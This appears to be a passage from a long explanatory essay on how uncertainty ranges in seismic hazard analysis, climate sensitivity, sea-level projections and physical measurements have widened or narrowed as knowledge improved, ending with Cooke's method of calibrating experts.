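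The experts also did not accept every alternative proposed. In 1998, a team led by Brian Wernicke used satellite positioning to estimate that the crust around Yucca Mountain was deforming at least ten times faster than the geological evidence implied, which would have meant much more active faults. The Level 4 experts heard the argument at a workshop and gave it little credence, partly because such fast movement should have left visible marks on the landscape. In 2004, Wernicke's team published better measurements from permanent stations, which supported the slower rate.

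The greatest controversy came when analysts extended the hazard curve to much rarer shaking. The repository had to be safe for 10,000 years, and an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in that period has an annual frequency of 1 in 100 million. At that frequency, the mean curve gave a peak acceleration of 11 g and a peak ground velocity of 13 metres per second. Nobody had recorded such strong shaking, and most qualified seismologists considered it physically impossible, according to *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013).

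These numbers came from analysts' use of a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, to describe how shaking varies between earthquakes. A fault near Yucca Mountain produces a large earthquake only once every 50,000 to 100,000 years, so shaking with a frequency of 1 in 100 million per year would occur in only one of every 1,000 to 2,000 such earthquakes. The calculated shaking keeps getting stronger as the frequency falls, whether or not the rock could transmit it.

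The Department of Energy funded a five-year research programme on the problem, and Hanks and colleagues describe several independent lines of evidence. One was a simulation of the worst earthquake the main fault could plausibly produce. It released almost all of the stress on the fault at once, and the ground surface slipped by 15 metres, more than twice the largest slip known for any comparable earthquake. Even then, the peak velocity was about 3.6 metres per second if the rock yielded under the strain and at most 5.8 if it did not.

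Other researchers looked for evidence of what had not happened. The rock at the depth of the planned repository is full of small cavities left by volcanic gas nearly 13 million years ago, and they are undamaged. On the mountain's west face, boulders stand balanced on narrow pedestals. If researchers can estimate how long a fragile feature has existed and how likely a given level of shaking is to break it, they can test the hazard curve. With p for the yearly chance of failure that the curve implies, and T for the feature's age in years, the chance of survival is:

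(1 − p)^T ≈ exp(−pT)

With one model of the rock's strength, the curve implies 4.5 damaging earthquakes per million years at the cavities, or about 54 over 12 million years, so the cavities would have had virtually no chance of surviving. For them to have even a 5% chance, the frequencies on the curve would have to be 18 times lower. With a second model of the rock's strength, they would have to be only 2.7 times lower. For five balanced rocks or stacks of rocks, the factor ranges from about 5 to 39.

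The balanced rocks are a strong constraint only if they have been precarious for a long time. Most of the estimated ages are over 50,000 years. If the rocks had been precarious for only 15,000 years, the researchers' minimum, they would constrain the curve much less. But the boulders below the cliffs support the same conclusion. Underground nuclear tests about 50 kilometres away produced ground velocities of about 5 metres per second, which shattered cliffs and covered the slopes with broken rock. The slopes at Yucca Mountain have relatively few boulders, and many of them have been there for hundreds of thousands of years.

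Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 mean curve was too high even at ordinary design frequencies, such as once in 10,000 years. They attributed the difference at those frequencies mainly to newer ground-motion models, which predict weaker shaking for the same earthquake. Two simplified calculations with the newer models gave results near the 15th percentile of the 1998 study, well below its median but still within its wide range. The Department of Energy later submitted revised curves that limited the most extreme shaking.

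### PEGASOS and its refinement

In 1999, the Swiss nuclear regulator required plant operators to reassess their earthquake hazard with a realistic treatment of uncertainty. The resulting Level 4 study, PEGASOS, covered four sites and finished in 2004. It estimated a much higher hazard than the operators' earlier studies had. The regulator accepted the method, but its reviewers found the range "rather broad" and thought further work might narrow it. The operators proposed reducing the estimated shaking by 20%, which the regulator allowed temporarily while they prepared a follow-up study.

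The follow-up, the PEGASOS Refinement Project, ran from 2008 to 2013. It aimed to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and the operators knew that this might not lower the estimated hazard. The final report, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013), points out that a narrower range could end up around the low, middle or high part of the old one.

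Renault reports that measuring the soil at the plants increased the uncertainty, although it had seemed a promising way to narrow the range. Contractors used several techniques, including sending seismic waves between boreholes and recording the ground's natural vibrations. Their results differed, and experts had to consider significantly different models of the same ground. A team using only one technique would have gained data without discovering these differences.

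Contractors also got notably different results when they ran one popular method on the same inputs with different software packages, and the project never fully explained why. Two independent contractors using another method got results that agreed closely.

According to the project's final report, site response contributed more uncertainty than it had in the original PEGASOS. There was a slight reduction for shaking with a frequency between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year, but for rarer shaking the new models increased the uncertainty by a factor of up to three. Renault's paper says instead that the experts had significantly reduced the site-response uncertainty by refining their models and no longer counting some uncertainties twice. The final report is the better guide to the completed study, because the journal accepted Renault's paper in 2012, before the project finished.

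The total range still narrowed. For rapid shaking at the surface, the ratio of the 95th fractile to the 5th fell from nearly 6 to about 3. The contribution from earthquake sources rose slightly, but the largest contribution, from the ground-motion models, fell a lot. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one dominates. The component figures below are invented, but they reproduce the reported totals and the direction of each change.

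| Spread from | PEGASOS | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake sources | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Ground-motion models | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Site response | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All three combined | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Ratio of 95th to 5th fractile | 6 | 3 |

Two of the three components become more uncertain, but the total falls by about 40%. The real results varied between sites. At the Mühleberg plant, where site response was especially uncertain, the refined study still had a ratio of about 7 at the surface.

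The regulator, by then called ENSI, did not accept the hazard results. ENSI (2015) approved the work on ground motion and site response but found the treatment of earthquake sources too weak. The project team had expected the sources to change little and had stopped consulting the source experts in 2011. A new earthquake catalogue then lowered the estimated hazard significantly, and the experts had no chance to reconsider their models once this became clear in 2013. Much of the change in estimated hazard therefore came from the part that had received the least effort. ENSI thought that the project had probably reduced the uncertainty, but that nobody could say with confidence by how much.

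ENSI then tried replacing the project's source model with one from the Swiss Seismological Service. According to ENSI's *PEGASOS*, a statement on the new hazard assumptions, this hybrid gave a higher hazard than either the refinement project or the Service's complete model. This can happen if the Service's source model gives a higher hazard than the project's, but the Service's ground-motion and site models give a lower one. In May 2016, ENSI ordered the plants to use the hybrid and reassess their safety. The refinement project had narrowed the range and lowered the mean hazard, and ENSI's correction raised the hazard again.

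### The dispute over higher estimates

PEGASOS also started an argument about why modern studies so often give higher hazards than old ones. From 2005, Jens-Uwe Klügel, who reviewed the study for the Swiss operators, published a series of papers criticising its results and the probabilistic method in general. Several PEGASOS experts published replies.

Julian Bommer and Norman Abrahamson, who had both worked on PEGASOS, argued in 2006 that many earlier studies had given low estimates because they neglected the scatter in ground motion or treated it wrongly. On this view, the new estimates corrected the old ones. Klügel blamed the method, including the way it combines expert opinions, and preferred to design for specific earthquake scenarios. The seismologist Zhenming Wang also blamed the method, arguing that it mishandles the scatter when it turns rare ground motions into very long return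 periods.

In the one-fault example, a fault with a median of 0.2 g would never produce 0.4 g if there were no scatter. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it would do so about once in 24,000 years, and with 0.6, about once in 8,100 years. An old study that left out the scatter could easily have underestimated the hazard, even if it was based on good knowledge of the fault.

But the critics were right to question how analysts estimated the scatter. Few sites have recorded many strong earthquakes, so analysts pooled records from many places and assumed that the variation between places equalled the variation over time at a single site. Stamatakos explains that this assumption counts consistent differences between sites as random scatter, and that the resulting large scatter was the main reason for the extreme values at Yucca Mountain. Newer models, including the one used in the Swiss refinement,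 treat more of those differences as epistemic uncertainty, which can lower the mean hazard for rare shaking. Researchers have also found that the lognormal distribution predicts too many extreme values. In one study, aftershocks of the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan produced fewer very high accelerations than a lognormal would give.

These findings support keeping the scatter in the calculation and estimating it better, but they don't establish that the PEGASOS hazard estimate was correct. The Swiss regulator didn't take up Klügel's alternative, and said at a 2006 workshop that it would consider only a probabilistic approach for nuclear plants.

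Bommer and Abrahamson's argument explains higher hazard estimates but not wider ranges. In the four-branch example, suppose an old study used a scatter of 0.4 and a new one uses 0.6, while the experts disagree about the fault and the median exactly as much as before. The mean frequency of shaking above 0.4 g rises by nearly 60%. The ratio of the highest of the four frequencies to the lowest falls from 17 to less than 8, so the range of frequencies narrows. For the level of shaking expected once in 10,000 years, however, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest rises slightly, from 2.0 to 2.4.

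### Thirty studies compared

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas's comparison of thirty published studies, all but one for nuclear facilities, is more useful than any single case for judging the effects of rigour in general. Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, and Yucca Mountain is famous partly because its results were so strange. Sixteen of the thirty studies did not formally follow the SSHAC guidelines. Of the other fourteen, one was at Level 1, three at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and three at Level 4.

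A study's SSHAC level had no clear relationship to the width of its range. Level 3 studies had a slightly larger average spread than studies outside the SSHAC process, but they differed less from each other, particularly for one-second shaking. This suggests that formality may do more to make studies consistent than to widen their ranges. Part of the consistency may also come from a common way of building ground-motion models.

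The table gives some of the individual results for shaking expected once in 10,000 years. The last column assumes a lognormal distribution.

| Study | Type of shaking | Spread | Ratio of 95th to 5th fractile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krško, Slovenia, 2005 | Peak acceleration | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Yucca Mountain, preliminary | One-second | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Yucca Mountain, Level 4 | One-second | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Hanford, Washington, bedrock | Peak acceleration | 0.8 | 14 |
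| Vogtle, Livermore | One-second | 1.2 | 52 |

Eight of the sites had more than one study, and at most of them the range narrowed over time. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas expected this, since later teams build on earlier data and experience. The range clearly widened only at Yucca Mountain. Hanford's range stayed the same, but its two studies appeared only a year apart. At Koeberg in South Africa, the first study, published in 2022, had a spread of about 1.2 for shaking expected once in 475 years, more than double the average. A more formal study two years later, an enhanced Level 2, narrowed the spread to nearer the average.

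The uncertainty ranges for Yucca Mountain and Koeberg both moved towards the typical width, one by widening and the other by narrowing. If rigour mainly makes unusual studies more typical, its effect on a range depends on how wide the range was at first. Two sites can't establish this, and some movement towards the average would happen by chance, because an unusually narrow or wide first result is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

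Geology affected the width of the range more than the level did. Ranges tended to be wider in stable regions, where there are fewer earthquakes to learn from. Adding the soil layer to the calculation sometimes narrowed the range, even though it brought in more uncertain inputs. At Hanford, the spread for peak acceleration was about 0.8 in bedrock and 0.45 at the soil surface, probably because soil weakens very strong shaking more than moderate shaking, which brings the top fractiles closer to the others.

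The evidence that formality makes little difference has important limits. There was only one study at Level 1 and three at Level 4, too few to support firm conclusions about those levels. The sites also differ in geology and in the amount of data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the procedure. The sixteen studies outside the SSHAC process were also rigorous, since nuclear regulators impose strict requirements on them and many of the later teams borrowed SSHAC methods. The comparison is therefore mostly between different kinds of rigorous study, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a rigorous study replaces a casual one.

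An earlier comparison, by Douglas and other colleagues in 2014, did find wider ranges in more formal studies. In Level 3 and Level 4 studies, the 84th fractile of shaking was typically about 2.5 times the 16th, a spread of about 0.46. In some regional and national studies it was only about 1.6 times, a spread of about 0.23. But its less formal studies covered whole regions or countries, whereas the 2026 paper included only studies of particular facilities. Their narrower ranges may have come from their purpose as much as from their lack of formality. For the Swiss site of Beznau, a 2024 comparison found that two national studies and one regional study had ranges similar to those of the two Level 4 studies.

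None of these comparisons shows which width was correct. No site has a long enough record to check estimates of shaking expected once in 10,000 years, although researchers can compare hazard maps with recorded shaking at much shorter return periods. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest using typical spreads as a benchmark, so that analysts look more closely at an unusually narrow or wide result. They also warn against anchoring, or giving too much weight to earlier studies. If analysts adjusted their logic trees until the spread looked normal, future studies would agree more closely even though no one had learned more about earthquakes.

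## Estimates of climate sensitivity since 1979

Anchoring may also have affected estimates of climate sensitivity, the global warming that would eventually follow from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, writing for the US National Academy of Sciences, estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2013, after decades of new satellites, ice cores and faster computers, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range. The IPCC halved the width of the range in its next report, in 2021.

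### The same numbers with different probabilities

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) brought the largest change, and the IPCC drew on it a year later.

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Stated confidence | Central estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | None | 3 |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | None | 2.5 |
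| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | "Likely" | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | At least 66% | About 3 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | At least 66% | None |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9 | 66% | 3.1 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | At least 66% | 3 |

Charney chose his range informally. According to Syukuro Manabe, who built one of the two climate models behind it, Charney subtracted half a degree from one model's result of about 2 °C and added half a degree to the other's result of about 4 °C. The group did not estimate the probability that the true value was within the range. By 2013 the IPCC gave the same range a probability of at least 66%. Sherwood and colleagues calculated a probability of 93%, and at least 82% under every alternative set of assumptions they considered plausible.

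The interval from 1.5 to 4.5 °C came to reflect much more knowledge, although its ends did not change. For a bell curve centred on 3 °C, raising the probability of that interval from 66% to 93% means cutting the standard deviation from about 1.6 °C to about 0.8 °C.

In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end of the range to 2 °C and put the chance of a value below 1.5 °C at less than 10%. Several studies of observed warming then produced low estimates, while other kinds of evidence still favoured higher ones. In 2013 the IPCC moved the lower end back to 1.5 °C and declined to give a best estimate, because the lines of evidence disagreed.

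Sherwood and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that halving the uncertainty would save an average of $10 trillion if governments responded optimally to the information.

### How feedbacks stretch the upper end

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses these feedbacks to explain why estimates of climate sensitivity have a long upper tail.

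Let f be the total feedback, the fraction of any warming that returns as further warming. The first 1.2 °C causes another 1.2f, which causes another 1.2f², and so on. The sum is:

warming = 1.2 °C × (1 + f + f² + …) = 1.2 °C / (1 − f)

The contributions of water vapour, ice, clouds and other processes add up to f. In climate models of the time, f was around 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. An f of 0.65 gives 3.4 °C of warming, while 0.52 (one standard deviation lower) gives 2.5 °C and 0.78 (one standard deviation higher) gives 5.5 °C. At two standard deviations below and above, the warming is 2.0 °C and 13 °C. Symmetrical uncertainty about f therefore produces asymmetrical uncertainty about the warming. At f = 1 the feedback would run away and the formula no longer applies.

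The formula also amplifies small errors in f. Near f = 0.65, an error of 0.01 changes the warming by about 0.1 °C, four times as much as near f = 0.3. Part of the range's width therefore comes from the strength of the feedbacks, and would remain even if scientists understood clouds as well as they understand water vapour.

### Would better physics narrow the range?

Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable improvements in physics would not narrow the range of climate sensitivity much. Roe said in a University of Washington press release that climate change does not work like the systems people are used to, in which halving the uncertainty in the physics roughly halves the uncertainty in the response.

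The table tests this with their own formula, using different standard deviations for f. The average f stays at 0.65, and the distribution is a bell curve cut off at f = 1.

| Standard deviation of f | Warming one standard deviation either side | Chance of more than 4.5 °C | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2–8.0 °C | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 0.13 | 2.5–5.5 °C | 26% | 20% | 6% |
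| 0.10 | 2.7–4.8 °C | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.065 | 2.9–4.2 °C | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

If scientists could understand the physics well enough to halve the standard deviation of the feedback factor, from 0.13 to 0.065, the chance of warming above 4.5 °C would fall from 26% to 10%, and the range of warming would shrink by more than half.

Roe and Baker drew their pessimistic conclusion from the fourth column. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau called the result a mathematical artefact in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* (2009). The probability that any quantity falls in a fixed interval just above the centre of its distribution is zero when there is no uncertainty. It rises as uncertainty grows, levels off, and then falls as the distribution spreads beyond the interval. Roe and Baker were looking at the range of uncertainty where this probability is level. By ordinary measures of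 width, such as the standard deviation or the interquartile range, the uncertainty in warming shrinks roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in f, or faster.

Roe and Baker can reasonably reply that a policymaker may care more about the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C than about a standard deviation, and Hannart and colleagues accept that this probability may be of practical interest. Roe and Baker also found that it remained hard to reduce when they replaced the bell curve with a distribution that had no extreme tail. The table shows why. As knowledge improves, some probability moves from this interval to values below 4.5 °C, but probability from above 8 °C replaces it. When the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C hardly changes, but the chance of more than 8 °C drops from 12% to 2%, which is progress for anyone worried about catastrophe.

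The climate scientist James Annan raised other objections on the blog julesandjames. He saw no good reason to use a bell curve that stops abruptly at f = 1. If the curve is still above zero at f = 1, it implies infinite average warming. The economist Martin Weitzman later based an argument about catastrophe on distributions with similar tails.

Annan also blamed the long tails on how researchers calculated them. Many started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of climate sensitivity up to some maximum as equally likely before the evidence is considered. If the maximum is 20 °C, this prior gives a nearly 80% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. Researchers then updated the prior with only one part of the evidence, such as the temperature record. Yet most of what scientists had observed since 1979, including the brief cooling after two large volcanic eruptions, fitted a middling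 value. Annan thought that researchers might also have been reluctant to leave a familiar range, and that high estimates were useful to people arguing for strong emissions cuts.

Roe and Baker suggested that some of the spread in f might be real variation in the strength of the feedbacks, which research could not remove. Annan answered that climate sensitivity is a single number. If a climate model with doubled carbon dioxide were run for 200 years from several starting points, the results would differ by less than 0.1 °C. RealClimate's *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007) accepted the formula but said it would be "quite wrong" to conclude that climate sensitivity is unknowable.

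### Combining three kinds of evidence

Annan was later one of the 25 authors of the Sherwood assessment, which did what he had asked for and used all the main evidence together. It drew on three kinds:

- Satellite observations and detailed models of how clouds, water vapour and other processes respond to warming.
- The warming since the nineteenth century.
- Ancient climates, especially the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the world was 3 to 7 °C colder, and a period about 3 million years ago when it was 1 to 5 °C warmer.

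For each kind of evidence, the team estimated a likelihood, L(S), which is how probable that evidence would be if climate sensitivity were S. If the three kinds are independent, Bayes' rule allows the likelihoods to be multiplied:

P(S | all the evidence) ∝ P(S) × L₁(S) × L₂(S) × L₃(S)

Suppose that each kind of evidence is five times as probable if climate sensitivity is 3 °C as it is if climate sensitivity is 1.5 °C. No single one settles the matter, but together they favour 3 °C by a factor of 125. (The team used a version of climate sensitivity based on the first 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. For the traditional version, the 66% range is 2.6 to 4.1 °C.)

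Sherwood and colleagues also describe what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be very low or very high. For a value of 1.5 °C or less, low clouds would have to counteract warming, which the satellite data do not indicate. Aerosols, tiny particles of pollution, would probably have to have had almost no cooling effect. Scientists would also have to be wrong about how cold the ice age was and how warm the earlier warm period was. A value above 4.5 °C would also require several surprises, but less far-fetched ones.

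Greater care made some kinds of evidence less conclusive. Earlier studies had often used simple models to estimate climate sensitivity from the observed warming. More detailed models showed that the ocean has warmed in a geographical pattern that favours sunlight-reflecting clouds. If the pattern is temporary, the warming so far understates future warming, and the temperature record is compatible with higher sensitivity than those studies had allowed. Sherwood and colleagues concluded that many published studies had overestimated how much a single kind of evidence could reveal. As in the Swiss earthquake project, the overall uncertainty fell even though some of its components grew.

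Multiplying likelihoods would give false precision if one mistake had affected several of them, so the team looked for shared errors. Some would largely cancel out. Misjudging the effect of aerosols, for example, might push the estimate from recent warming one way and the estimate from the dusty ice age the other. The team worried most about misreading the ocean's warming pattern, which could push the estimates from recent warming and from physical processes in the same direction. In a simplified calculation with just those two kinds of evidence, allowing for this error widened the 90% range only from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C.

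The team also tried removing evidence completely and changing the prior.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without recent warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without physical processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without ancient climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Uniform prior on climate sensitivity | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Uniform prior, without physical processes | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

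The last two rows support Annan's complaint about priors. The upper tail of an estimate depends more on the prior when a study uses less evidence. A uniform prior raises the top of the 90% range by 1 °C when the team uses all the evidence, and by 1.7 °C when it leaves out physical processes.

These tests cannot rule out a mechanism that nobody has thought of, and the team admits that it had no good way to model one. The team argues that a strong unknown cloud feedback should have left traces in recent warming or in ancient climates, unless another unknown effect hid it. This is a good argument against very large errors but a weaker one against moderate errors.

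In Roe and Baker's formula, a climate sensitivity of 2.6 to 3.9 °C corresponds to an f between 0.54 and 0.69, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.08, down from 0.13 in 2007. The formula then gives about a 7% chance of more than 4.5 °C, the same figure that Sherwood and colleagues calculated. Roe and Baker's formula therefore still works well, although they were too pessimistic about narrowing the range. They were right that the upper end would be harder to lower. Under the least favourable of the Sherwood team's plausible assumptions, the 66% range still reaches 4.5 °C and the chance of exceeding that is 18%, so nearly all of the improvement since 2013 that holds even under those assumptions is at the lower end.

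### Why the climate models spread out

As the assessed range narrowed, the range across climate models widened. Sherwood and colleagues report that climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in one generation of models and from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the next. Much of the increase at the upper end came from changes in how the models represented clouds, especially over the Southern Ocean.

The spread of the models' climate sensitivities is not a probability range, because research centres build each model to simulate the climate as well as they can, and nobody selects the models so that their range has a 66% or 90% chance of containing the true value. A more realistic treatment of one kind of cloud can also expose an error elsewhere in the model that the old treatment had been offsetting. Sherwood and colleagues chose not to use the models' climate sensitivities as evidence. They used models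 mainly to work out what the observations should look like for a given sensitivity, and a model with a sensitivity of 5.6 °C doesn't make that value easier to reconcile with evidence from the ice age. The IPCC took a similar approach in 2021. Its range would have widened if it had published the spread of the latest models instead.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies disagree mostly about the upper half of the range. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that models with a climate sensitivity below 2.5 °C fail to reproduce the increase that satellites have measured since 2001 in how fast the Earth is gaining heat. That year James Hansen and colleagues argued for a value of about 4.5 °C, well above the IPCC's best estimate.

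A 2026 newsletter by justdean, in *Climate Sensitivity*, compares Hansen's figure with a range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C from Cooper and one of 3 to 5 °C from Bimpiri. The two ranges overlap between 3 and 4.1 °C, and the newsletter places most of the serious disagreement between about 3 and 4 °C. The overlap is only a rough guide, because ranges are comparable only if they have the same probability. Cooper and colleagues published theirs as a 90% range, so it should be compared with the IPCC's 90% range of 2 to 5 °C, not its narrower 66% range. Cooper's range is substantially narrower than the IPCC's 90% range, mostly because its upper end is lower, and the upper end is where Hansen disagrees.

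The temperature record should become more informative over the next few decades. Carbon dioxide is accumulating while aerosol pollution is falling, so observed warming will depend less on the poorly understood cooling from aerosols.

### Disconcerting learning

Four years after arguing that better physics would narrow the range, the same three researchers and a colleague argued that learning might widen it. *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty* (Hannart, Ghil and colleagues, 2013) defines disconcerting learning as improved knowledge that leaves people more uncertain. Unlike negative learning, it can bring them closer to the truth.

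This typically happens when evidence is surprising but inconclusive, like the first cracked valve in the earlier example. It is more likely when the distribution is lopsided, as it is for climate sensitivity. Suppose a new study of clouds cuts the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.11 but raises the central estimate from 0.65 to 0.72. Scientists would then know f more precisely, but the range of warming within one standard deviation would widen by a third, from 2.5–5.5 °C to 3.1–7.1 °C. If the study had instead lowered the central estimate to 0.58, the range would have narrowed to 2.3–3.9 °C, about half its original width.

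The two papers are compatible because the 2009 paper held the central estimate fixed and the 2013 paper let it move. Both are consistent with the law of total variance, which applies only on average and so allows uncertainty to rise at times. In *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, Cooke and Wielicki (2018) modelled what future observations might show and likewise found cases in which a new satellite measurement would increase the uncertainty. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues conclude that the width of the range is a poor measure of progress in climate science.

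In *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2013) applied the idea to a slowdown in surface warming that had begun around 1998. She argued that the slowdown should have made the IPCC less confident, and criticised it for becoming more confident that humans had caused recent warming. The IPCC did, however, widen its range for climate sensitivity that year. Surface warming later sped up again, and researchers found reasons why the temperature record had seemed to favour low values. The lower end of the range then rose to 2.5 °C, higher than before the slowdown. This roughly matches the course that Hannart, Ghil and colleagues describe, in which a surprise widens the range until further evidence explains it.

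### Was the 2013 widening good news?

Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser argued in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* that lowering the bottom of the range from 2 to 1.5 °C may have been bad news, even though it made mild warming more plausible. Damage probably rises faster than temperature, so one degree more of warming adds more harm than one degree less prevents. If the average stays the same, a wider range then means more expected damage.

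They illustrated this with two simple distributions that fit the IPCC's statements.

| Warming (°C) | Probability, 2007 | Probability, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | – | 4% |
| 1.4 | 7% | 13% |
| 1.75 | 10% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 66% | – |
| 3.32 | – | 56% |
| 4.75 | 13% | 13% |
| 6.25 | 4% | 4% |

Both versions have an average of 3.12 °C and the same chance of extreme warming. But if damage is proportional to the square of the warming, expected damage is about 3.6% higher in the 2013 version. It would still be about 1% higher if the middle value were 3.25 °C, even though that would lower the average to 3.08 °C.

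The argument depends on that middle value. If it had stayed at 3.0 °C while the lower values became more likely, expected damage would have fallen by about 7%, and the widening would have been good news. Because the IPCC had withdrawn its best estimate, nobody could tell from its published range whether the middle value had changed. Freeman and colleagues interpreted the withdrawal itself as making the distribution less peaked. In their model, this too raised the amount society should be willing to pay to avoid warming.

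They found exceptions. Greater uncertainty about temperature can reduce the case for paying now if the hottest futures are also the richest and society gives little weight to losses among the rich. Their conclusion is about the value of avoiding warming and does not mean the IPCC was wrong to widen its range.

### Sea level

Projections of sea level rise have widened at the top, mainly because models expanded to include more processes. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.26 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s under its highest emissions scenario, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet model it. In 2013, with some of that flow included, the range for 2100 under a similar scenario was 0.52 to 0.98 metres. The second range lies almost entirely above the first, although the two are not strictly comparable because their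 scenarios, dates and stated probabilities differ.

In 2021 the IPCC published two ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The main range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The other, 0.63 to 1.60 metres, included poorly understood processes, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs once the floating ice in front of them has gone. The lower ends are identical because these processes would mostly speed up ice loss. The IPCC had low confidence in the wider range because there is little evidence about how fast such cliffs would collapse. But the main range is "likely" only on the assumption that these processes stay unimportant this century, and the IPCC did not estimate the probability of that.

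## Were the earlier narrow ranges right? Checks against later outcomes

Nobody will know until 2100 which of the IPCC's sea-level ranges was wide enough, but in other fields researchers have already compared old ranges with actual outcomes. These comparisons matter because a wider range is an improvement only if the narrower one was overconfident.

### Error bars in physics

In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he missed by about four times his stated error. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old published values of this and other constants with the best modern ones, and newer results often lay outside the old error bars. The paper counted a new result as a surprise if it was more than 2.3 standard deviations from the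 old one, which would happen about 2% of the time if errors followed a bell curve.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, ran a much larger test that does not require knowing the true value. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. For results x₁ and x₂ with uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another reports 110 ± 4, z is 2. The last column of the table gives the factor by which every error bar would have to grow for 95% of pairs to agree as well as a bell curve predicts.

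| Type of measurement | z above 2 | z above 5 | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 1.8 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 3.7 |
| Laboratories measuring the same thing | 35% | 12% | 4.6 |

For physical constants, 42% of pairs had a z above 1, only slightly more than the expected 32%, but a z above 5 was more than 100,000 times as common as expected. Multiplying every error bar by 3.7 would therefore make most of them too wide. It would be more accurate to leave the middle of the distribution roughly as it is and make the tails much longer.

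Some of the extreme errors come from causes that nobody had considered. Physicists ran a large particle collider near Geneva for five years before they learned that electric trains were affecting their measurements. Current leaking from the railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field.

The stated uncertainty of physical constants has halved roughly every seven or eight years, but measurements made since 2000 disagree with each other, relative to their error bars, at least as badly as older ones. Results were much better for physical standards, such as length and mass, at the six most active national laboratories, where Bailey found that the disagreements came close to a bell curve. Disagreements among the same laboratories' chemical measurements, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, still had long tails.

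The true record may be worse than these figures. Physics results published close together in time agree better than results published far apart, probably because researchers share methods or hesitate to publish a value that looks odd.

### Expert ranges and Cooke's method

People who estimate from judgement do worse than people with instruments. Their 90% ranges usually contain the true value only 40% to 60% of the time. According to a draft review for the US Climate Change Science Program, CCSP (2008), the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges in 5% to 50% of cases, depending on the experiment. Their 50% ranges usually contained it only 20% to 40% of the time.

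In Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff contrasts political experts, whose confidence readers should discount, with weather forecasters, who know how much they know. Forecasters state a probability of rain and soon find out whether it rained. Fischhoff argues that nobody can tell which kind of expert they are dealing with unless experts state their confidence explicitly and somebody checks it against experience.

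The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the real questions and a set of calibration questions from the same field. The organisers already know the answers to the calibration questions or will soon learn them. For each question, the expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

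The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would match this pattern at least as badly by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two. Suppose one expert's ranges contain four of ten answers, with three answers above the ranges and three below, and another's contain eight, with one above and one below. If the answers inside the ranges split evenly around the medians, the accuracy scores are about 0.002 and 0.83. Even if the first expert's ranges are narrow enough to get twice the second expert's score for narrowness, the second expert gets more than 200 times the weight.

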